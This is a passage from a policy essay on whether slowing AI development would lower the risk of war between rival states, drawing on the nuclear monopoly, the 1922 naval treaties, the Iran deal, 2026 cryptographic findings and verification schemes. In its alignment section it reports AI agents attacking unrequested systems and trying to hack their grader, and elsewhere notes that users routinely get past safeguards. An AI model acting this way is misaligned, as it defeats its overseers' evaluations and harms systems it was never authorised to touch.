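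The simplest reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Just over a month after Hiroshima, Air Force planners had asked for at least 123, a number the stockpile did not reach until about 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

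Using the bombs would have been slow. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour during the monopoly, reports that 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them until mid-1948. These planes needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so readying the 1948 stockpile would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack. No bomber crew hit the target, and the typical miss was nearly two miles.

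Meanwhile the Red Army could have taken Western Europe. In March 1949 Britain estimated that the Western allies had about ten divisions to meet a Soviet attack, while the Soviet Union had around 175. American intelligence thought Soviet forces could overrun the continent in six months, and some analysts said two. The American plan was to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for as long as necessary, raise a large army and then fight its way back, much as in the Second World War. In the bargaining models' terms, war would still have destroyed a great deal of what both sides wanted, despite the bomb.

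Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among planners after 1945, but says they tended to be cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal. One contributor to an online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people other than in self-defence was politically unacceptable, and concludes that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on its holder's values. The definition used here does not account for this, since a state that could impose its terms may not be willing to do what that takes.

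American officials also thought they had more time. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that a 1949 American intelligence report put the first Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 and at the earliest in 1950. The Soviets tested one months after the report. The declining state in the earlier illustration attacked in the last year before the jump, but the United States did not know it was in its last year. A better forecast might have made the period more dangerous by encouraging a similar attack.

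The American nuclear monopoly did have some effect. Soviet leaders gave way over northern Iran, the Turkish Straits and a share in the occupation of Japan. When they cut the land routes to Berlin in June 1948, they let the American airlift run, allowed trade with the western half of the city to continue, and did not prepare for a wider war. They lifted the blockade in 1949 after failing to stop the creation of a West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but reports little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered it when making decisions about Berlin.

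None of this changed Soviet policy on the issues Moscow cared about most. It kept control of Eastern Europe and built the bomb in a crash programme it could barely afford. Negotiations over international control of atomic energy also failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946. Under the American plan that reached the United Nations, the United States would give up its bombs after an international authority had taken control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet counterproposal called for the bombs to be destroyed first, so each government was asking the other to take the step that would leave it exposed.

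The history of the atomic bomb supports Fearon and others who expect AI inventions to turn into usable power slowly. The bomb was a sudden breakthrough, but an arsenal that could decide a war took years to build, and the Soviet Union caught up in the meantime. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 weapons. If it had had that many in 1946, both countries might have behaved differently. The time it took to build the arsenal mattered more than the date of the breakthrough, so a slowdown in AI would matter more if it lengthened the equivalent step than if it only delayed the breakthrough.

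But AI might help build its successors, which atomic bombs could not do, and cyber tools need no bombers or assembly crews, so the leader in AI might not have to wait four years for an arsenal.

A leading state might also use force to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war over AI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not fight to preserve it. This is somewhat reassuring, but U.S. weakness in Europe and a poor forecast of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb both contributed to that restraint, and neither might apply to a future leader in AI.

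### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battle fleets. Japan spent about a third of its 1921 budget on its navy, but it could not win a naval race without limits because the American economy was several times the size of its own. Power was beginning to shift toward the United States.

In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington that stopped it. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, finished or half built, and agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty also set total tonnages:

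| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each. Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of America's total battleship tonnage, but Japan accepted 60 percent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's cables and knew it would accept that figure. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan much harder.

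This bargain is close to the solution in Chadefaux's model, since the rising state gave up part of its future strength. The agreement was also unusually easy to check, because a battleship takes years to build and no country can hide one.

The governments used the interval mainly to save money and to compete in other ways. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built cruisers until the London treaty of 1930 capped those as well. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and carriers later replaced the battleship as the most important ship in a fleet. A cap on computing power could similarly push developers towards better methods, which might end up mattering more than the computing power itself.

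The governments spent very little of that time on a settlement that could outlast the limits. In a companion treaty, the signatories promised to respect China's independence, but none had agreed to enforce the promise, and Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. By then the limits had also become a grievance in Japan, where naval officers and nationalists attacked the London treaty as a surrender. In November 1930 a gunman shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister whose government had signed the treaty, and he died the next year.

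In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The much larger American response came in July 1940, after Germany had conquered France, when Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the navy. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, then at about 70 percent of American strength, would fall to about 30 percent by 1944.

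As a share of the two fleets combined, that is a drop from 41 to 23 percent in three years, or about six points a year. This measures only naval power, but it is close to the fastest shift Powell found between any two great powers. Japan attacked in December 1941. The American oil embargo that summer made the decision more urgent, but Japanese leaders also knew their chances would only get worse.

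It is debatable whether the treaties made this shift harder to manage. They limited fleets but not the shipyards, steelworks and economies behind them. The United States left its naval potential unused for years, partly because Congress was slow to build even what the treaties allowed, and then built ships very quickly. The unused potential was an overhang in the sense used earlier, and it made the later shift steeper. But without the treaties, Japan would have fallen behind sooner in a race in the 1920s, if Congress had been willing to pay for one. The war also had causes that no ratio of battleships would have removed, above all Japan's invasion of China. The treaties probably kept naval rivalry cheap and fairly calm for more than a decade, but they left the underlying imbalance as large as before.

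Monteiro and Debs offer another explanation for why a weaker state would fight, which they apply to the Second World War. In their model, a dominant state can hold back a challenger's economy by controlling its access to resources and trade, and cannot credibly promise to stop. War becomes possible once the lost growth is worth more than what the two sides would lose by fighting. International institutions that bind the dominant state reduce the danger. By this reasoning, a limit on AI that the leading state accepted for itself would be safer than one it imposed on a rival by cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

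The comparison with AI is weakest on verification and warning time. Inspectors could count battleships, which had no civilian use. Two years' notice of withdrawal from a naval treaty also gave the other parties time to respond, because a new battleship took four or five years to finish. A developer that left an AI agreement with its chips and methods intact might need only a few months to build a more capable system.

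### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's July 2015 agreement with six world powers comes closest to a deliberate slowdown. Its designers worked from a single number, which diplomats call "breakout time": how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. American officials put this at two to three months before the deal and at a year or more under it. The same worry about a quick breakout arises with any limit on AI.

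| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100 | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest level of enrichment | 20 percent, until early 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant under a mountain | Yes | No | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Little | Continuous | 20 years |

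In exchange, the other powers lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The deal made a violation slower, which gave other governments about a year to notice and respond. It also postponed the date at which Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry, but did nothing about how strong Iran would be once the limits expired.

Critics focused on that last point, arguing that Iran could wait, grow richer as sanctions ended, and then expand its programme openly with international approval. President Obama conceded to NPR in April 2015 that by the thirteenth to fifteenth year the time Iran needed to make a bomb might shrink almost to zero. Supporters replied that ten to fifteen years was a long time, that inspectors would learn much about the programme, and that the parties could negotiate another agreement or Iran could have a different government. Without a deal, Iran was already within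 months of having the material for a bomb.

The United States left the agreement before either prediction could be properly tested. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so in May 2018, although inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. The stronger side could not bind its next government, a difficulty that Chadefaux had described in general terms, whereas most discussion of the deal had been about whether Iran would keep its word.

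Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

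Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and two other sites. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for the highly enriched uranium. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to restore United Nations sanctions, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire. The United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign on 28 February 2026, again while talks were under way, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April.

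If everyone had kept to the deal, Iran would have had no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in June 2025 and would still have been about a year from a bomb's worth of material. The limits on centrifuges would have begun to loosen around the start of 2026, and those on the stockpile around 2031. The crisis came early because the deal collapsed. Opponents see this history as confirmation that the deal could only have postponed a confrontation, but we don't know whether one would have come anyway in the 2030s. The deal demonstrably gained a little over two years, under close inspection, before the United States withdrew. Nobody negotiated the further settlement in that time that was supposed to make the delay worthwhile.

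The timing of the attacks also fits the preventive theory's idea that a longer warning period lets rivals wait. Israel and the United States held back while Iran was a year from a bomb and struck once it was days or weeks away. But Israel had another reason to act when it did, because it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, the year before. The attackers were much stronger than Iran, as *Unfair fights* would predict.

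An AI agreement would have trouble copying the deal's one-year warning period, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. Suppose inspectors cap a country's chips so that a forbidden training run would take twelve months. If methods improve threefold a year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same run would take four months a year later and about six weeks the year after that. To keep the warning period at a year, the parties would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year or find a way to limit the methods too.

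Knowledge was hard to limit even in the case of uranium enrichment. After 2019, Iranian engineers learned to build and run much faster centrifuges than the 2015 nuclear deal had allowed them to use for enrichment. A new agreement could remove the machines and air strikes could destroy them, but the surviving engineers would still know how to build them.

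## Evidence on what added time buys

Governments did not use the time they gained from the naval treaties or the Iran deal to build a settlement that could outlast the limits. Supporters of an AI slowdown have to explain why it would be different. In the bargaining models, a delay prevents a war only if, before the power shift arrives, the shift gets smaller, fighting gets more destructive, or the rising state finds a way to bind itself. Supporters mostly hope a delay will bring better alignment research, stronger defences, tools for checking an agreement, and trust between governments. These develop at very different speeds, and not all depend on slower AI progress.

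### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thought this made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and could do little deception or hacking. He compares studying them for such dangers to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

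Amodei has changed his mind because today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. His main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

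Researchers can probably learn more from current models than from those of 2023, but it is much harder to say how much another year would help. METR can measure the length of software tasks a model can complete, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how far a model can be trusted, so even last year's progress in alignment is hard to judge. Amodei's estimate is the judgement of a well-informed chief executive whose company would lose ground if it slowed down alone, but not if its competitors had to slow down too.

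The value of a limit also depends on which research it slows. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic too, thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so AI systems will have to do much of the work, but even they will need time. In the earlier example of runaway growth, the step from a capability of 8 to 16 lasts seven and a half months. If AI does safety research at ten times the human pace, it can do about six years' worth of human work in that time. A limit that halves the pace of capability research alone doubles this to about twelve years' worth. If a limit instead halves the computing power for everything, safety research slows too and the total stays at about six years' worth, though people would still have twice as long to read the results and decide what to do. A complete halt could be worse, because it might stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

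Success in alignment would do little to reassure a rival. In the bargaining illustration, the most B could get by waiting fell from $632 to $579 when there was a 10 percent chance that A's jump would ruin both countries. Removing that danger would bring the figure back to $632, which is still less than the $1,280 B could get by attacking.

Success could even make A more willing to go ahead. A's leaders would rather not make the jump if they think it has a 60 percent chance of ruining both countries, but they would prefer to make it if two years of research cut that risk to 10 percent. A's fear would then no longer protect B. Reliable control over what an AI system refuses to do would be a more useful result for bargaining, because a state could offer that refusal as a guarantee.

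Slowing AI would also delay any cures it makes possible. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay would mean about three million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.4 points. A year of productive safety research might well lower the risk that much, but if the year were wasted, those people would die without any reduction in risk.

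### Adaptation periods

The time available to build defences is clearer. The best AI models cost more and more to build, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, others can soon reach it cheaply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which needed at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

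In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Toner thinks companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner.

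Toner doesn't think governments should try to prevent the spread forever. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Bernardi and colleagues add that restricting a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, also hinders students and people trying to cure diseases. Better defences avoid some of that interference.

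Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, this could mean catching intruders earlier, making attacks less likely to succeed, and keeping spare equipment and repair plans ready. They also stress that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. In Britain, pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not just because people became more careful.

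These periods may now be very short. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. But Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are only four months behind the best closed ones, so attackers may not have to wait that long. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

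Toner accepts that society may run out of time to adapt. Hospitals and water companies may be unable to change their systems quickly enough, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner would be pessimistic about society's chances. A proportional slowdown would help if it lengthened the followers' lag, for instance from four months to eight.

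Toner's argument is about terrorists and criminals, and she says it does not apply to the most advanced systems or to AI that escapes human control. Rival states are in a different position because the leading state can use a new cyber capability against them before criminals or anyone else has it. A longer adaptation period therefore helps a rival only if the rival knows what to defend against.

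When a rival does know, added time keeps the peace most directly by allowing for defences, which can shrink the jump in power. In the bargaining illustration, B had no reason to attack if something held A's final chance of winning to 45 percent instead of 90. Defences that protect a state's ability to retaliate also keep war damaging for an attacker.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

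Computers use cryptography to exchange secrets and prove who they are, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

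AI had improved very quickly at this kind of work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Just over four months later, the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

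A replacement already existed. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for algorithms that could resist quantum computers, and it published its first standards in 2024. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, unless it undermined every hard problem that cryptographers use.

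In separate work, Anthropic also found that the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards was somewhat weaker than experts had thought. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the disclosure of the two findings, one published and one still secret, as messy and confusing. NIST (2026) reviewed the published work and remains confident in the standards, but urged organisations to switch to them faster.

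How much time they need varies enormously:

| Organisation | Planned end of the switch | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| US federal government | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| British organisations with critical systems or high-value data (most important work only) | 1 January 2031 | 4 years |

If a rival laboratory is four months behind and finds the same weaknesses by April 2027, almost none of the organizations in the table would be ready. If a slowdown stretched the lag to eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI would be ready but the governments would not. The lag would have to be about four years to give the US government until late 2030. The four-month figure comes from general benchmarks, so a rival could be further behind in codebreaking, or ahead. It might also find the weaknesses sooner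 because it now knows that they exist.

More time would not guarantee a faster switch. Hurst (2026) recalls in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which protects internet addresses from forgery. Nearly seventeen years later, public scans still find federal sites without it.

A clear warning seems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption more. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but moved it to the first half of 2027 after making the discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks, told their operators to move faster. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies backed the government's advice the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).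 An executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

If AI progress had run at half speed since NIST published its standards in August 2024, the discoveries might have come around the start of 2029 instead of in 2026. Google would then have been close to finishing its switch. But there would also have been less pressure to hurry, and many other organisations might have started later. Defenders would benefit most from an early warning followed by a long delay before anyone could use the attack, and slower AI progress provides only the delay.

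Attackers can also use the added time. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Hurst points out that even if an organisation upgrades its systems next year, anyone who recorded its traffic today will still have a copy. Each month before the upgrade therefore does permanent damage to the security of secrets that have to last.

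Withholding the details also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to fix first. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's advice that some of the most common elliptic-curve algorithms are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was not convinced, because the agency already preferred the alternatives in its older guidance. Large companies can replace everything, but a security executive quoted by Otto expects the switch to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

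What matters most to rival states is that Washington learned of the weaknesses first. Nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses allow a practical attack. If they do, the United States could have an intelligence advantage until other countries change their systems. The advantage might go beyond spying, because someone who can forge digital signatures can pass off a malicious software update as genuine. Such an attack on the systems that carry launch orders could weaken a nuclear deterrent by making many parts of it fail at once.

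But the new standards are public, so China and Russia also learned from the American warning what to install. A government seeking a decisive advantage would have had good reason to keep quiet. In this case, disclosure probably did more than the delay to limit a jump in power.

The companies also argue against restricting their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good objection to a slowdown in one country but a much weaker one to a limit that binds everyone. The companies slowed only the spread of a dangerous result, not the progress of their models. The episode is therefore better evidence for keeping such results secret while defenders prepare than for or against slowing AI as a whole.

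### Tools for checking limits on AI

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect cheating. Governments can already photograph data centres from satellites, estimate how much electricity they use and track sales of advanced chips. These methods can reveal a large site, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or processing a hospital's records. To find that out, inspectors would need either access to the site or hardware that can report what a chip is doing without revealing its owner's secrets.

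Estimates of how long such hardware would take are vague. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says some hardware mechanisms could be in use quickly, while others may need several years of research. Patell and Guest cite an estimate of "several years" for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would let a chip enforce agreed rules on its own use.

Little of this work had begun by early 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that ordinary computer security rarely deals with cases where a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be helping their government deceive an inspector. Research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025. With so little funding, a slowdown alone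 might have achieved almost nothing.

Money cannot remove all of the waiting either. The same work recommends building and piloting the tools, then having some of the world's best hackers or intelligence agencies try to break them, before manufacturing them in quantity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for starting early because some mechanisms require steps that must be done in sequence. Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023 don't apply here, because engineers did not need today's AI models to start designing such hardware. If they had started in 2023, they might have had some of it by now.

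A slowdown can prolong the period in which unmonitored chips make up a large share of the world's computing power. Suppose every new chip carries a monitoring device from next year on, and nobody throws away the old chips. If the total number of chips doubles every year, 88 percent will have the device after three years. If a treaty holds growth to 25 percent a year, only 49 percent will. The number of unmonitored chips is the same in both cases, but their larger share under the treaty makes hiding some of them more rewarding. A treaty of this kind would have to register or replace the old chips as well.

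International institutions have taken longer still. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. In 1997, after its inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret programme, the agency adopted its model agreement for finding undeclared sites. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls have needed continuing investment and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for now, but a weakening one, since developers need fewer of them each year for the same result.

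States may not need perfect verification tools, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests combining several imperfect ones. Two methods that each catch 60 percent of violations would together catch 84 percent if they failed independently. If both could miss the same violations, such as those at a secret data centre, they might together catch no more than 60 percent. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes, could start work much sooner than new hardware could be ready, but a foreign government would have to trust the evaluators.

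Better verification would make a promise to stay below a limit more believable and give B more warning of a breakout. But it would not help enforce a promise about how A will behave after gaining a decisive advantage, because by then B might see A break the promise and be unable to respond.

### Reassurance through costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd offers a more hopeful account of rivalry in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his theory, a state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it. A state can't prove that it is trustworthy by saying so, because an aggressive state would say the same. It can show this by making a concession that is small enough for a trustworthy state to risk but too large for an aggressive state to accept.

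Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States would. He then withdrew from Afghanistan, announced a cut of 500,000 troops and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd argues that these steps convinced Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. This took only a few years after four decades of hostility, so trust can grow much faster than institutions if leaders are willing to take risks.

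Suppose that a state loses 20 points by scrapping some missiles if it only wants security, and 60 if it was planning to use them. Either kind of state gains 50 points from being trusted. The peaceful state scraps its missiles and the aggressive one does not, so the rival can tell them apart.

This may stop working with advanced AI. If the state expects to gain a decisive advantage, being left alone until then might still be worth 50 to a peaceful government but 500 to an aggressive one, which would therefore give up 60 to look peaceful. Patell and Guest show in a model that no advance sacrifice, however large, can separate the two types in such a case, because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack.

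A penalty that a state suffers only if it breaks its promise can still make the promise credible. If the penalty is larger than the gain from exploiting dominance, even an aggressive government will keep its word, so the rival doesn't have to know whether the government is aggressive. But it is hard to make the penalty that large. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't enough, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would care less about what other countries thought.

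Patell and Guest therefore consider putting something valuable in the hands of a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a sum of money, the chips could stay there indefinitely while remaining useful to their owner. But a very powerful state might take them back by force, and the more chips it agreed to send abroad, the harder it would be to win domestic support for the plan.

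Another approach is to remove the ability to attack. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Weapons could have built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. The bargaining models imply that A's usable power should be capped, and these guarantees would cap it. Progress in alignment research could make the guarantees about AI systems more reliable, and better verification could help rivals believe them.

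Both still need much more work. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and be confident that no secret ones existed. An AI that kept its promise might still help build a successor that didn't, or make a scientific discovery with military uses. A rule that no later version could change would be dangerous if it turned out to be a bad one.

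Some weaker measures could start now. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, or let more members of Congress oversee secret AI weapons programmes. None would be enough alone, and some could backfire. New rules for AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that the weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest think rivals are hardest to reassure when they are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. They doubt that their measures could completely reassure such rivals. But if the rivals expect to catch up eventually, the measures might only have to hold for a limited time. A slowdown would shorten that time if it narrowed the lead and extend it if it prolonged the lead.

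How much a peaceful record helps depends on what B thinks an aggressive A would do while waiting. Suppose A's power is about to jump, and B does not know whether A will keep to today's terms or exploit its new strength. With the same stakes as in the earlier case of secret arming, B attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 38 percent.

B initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is aggressive. A slowdown gives B five years to watch how A uses smaller advantages. If an aggressive A has a 30 percent chance of revealing itself each year, five peaceful years lower B's estimate to 14 percent. But if every aggressive government would be patient enough to behave well until the jump, B's estimate stays at 50 percent. If half of them would be that patient, it falls to 37 percent, barely low enough to prevent an attack.

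Governments can also change once they become dominant. Suppose B's estimate has fallen to 14 percent, but B sees a 30 percent chance that a peaceful A would turn aggressive after the jump. The total risk is then 40 percent, and B attacks despite five peaceful years. A sixth peaceful year would bring the risk just below the threshold for attacking. If the chance of A turning aggressive were 40 percent, no number of peaceful years would be enough, and B would need a guarantee that did not depend on A's intentions.

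## Scenarios and game theory: who slows down, and what happens when the limit ends

A slowdown can bind one company, the companies of one country and its allies, or every major rival. Who takes part affects how long the slowdown can last and whether the gap between rivals shrinks.

### Slowing down alone

Suppose the leading company is four months ahead and stops training more capable models. It then has four months for safety research before the follower catches up. If it halves its pace instead, the follower needs eight months to catch up, but the leader makes four months' worth of progress in that time, so it still gains only four months.

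The nearest competitor may be much closer than that. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, puts two American companies one month behind the leader. A cautious leader could then slow down by only a month before they caught up. If the American lead over China is four months, it would shrink only to three, because the next American company would then be in front, and China's bargaining position would hardly change.

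A company can also drop out of the race permanently. Carlsmith points out that such a company could still do safety research and give the results away, but the companies that kept racing would remain as dangerous as before.

### Slowing down with allies

A government can slow all the companies in its country at once. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this approach because governments already regulate industries such as aviation in a similar way. Before each risky step, a company would have to convince an independent regulator that the step was safe, and the regulator would keep the company's methods secret from its competitors. If close allies adopted similar rules, they could slow down for as long as their lead over China lasted, rather than only as long as one company's lead over the next.

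Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. As the gap closed, China would have less reason to fear sudden American dominance, and the two countries would have more room to bargain. But if the pause continued after China caught up, the United States would then be the side with a reason to attack.

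Opponents of a one-sided slowdown think it would give up the lead that could persuade China to negotiate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks talks with China about AI safety are most promising when the United States is far ahead. It also expects a close race to make companies release models without careful testing. Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength, which Carlsmith quotes, would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference once the United States was clearly going to win.

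The naval treaty of 1922 gives this argument some support, since the United States could have outbuilt Japan. But the United States also agreed to limit its own navy, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer would depend on a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had won. A lead is probably most useful in a negotiation when the leader offers to limit it while the rival can still resist.

A lead can also give its holder time for safety research. An alliance that was 18 months ahead could spend a year on safety and still be six months ahead. This is a good reason to want a lead, but it also gives every country a reason to race, and Carlsmith notes that if everyone races, nobody may have much of a lead to use. The chip controls that Anthropic recommends also carry a risk, since in Monteiro and Debs's model a dominant state can provoke a war by holding back a challenger's growth.

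### Slowing down together

When all the major rivals slow down, none of them has to end its slowdown because another is catching up. Whether the gap closes depends partly on how much the follower relies on its own research, as in the earlier calculation, and partly on the rules of the agreement.

Carlsmith describes one rule that would tend to close the gap between the leader and its rival. Under this rule, nobody may train a more capable model until international inspectors agree that it is safe. The inspectors would have to study the leader's methods, and some might secretly work for its rival, so the leader would have to assume that its secrets would leak. A complete halt avoids this problem because there is nothing to approve, but it also blocks progress that would have been safe.

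The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a joint slowdown, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies would have to be open about nearly everything except the trained models. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Washington is least likely to accept the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

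In Chadefaux's model, the rising state gives up some of its future strength because its rival would otherwise attack. An American government that does not expect China to attack would need another reason to give up its lead, such as fear of the technology itself.

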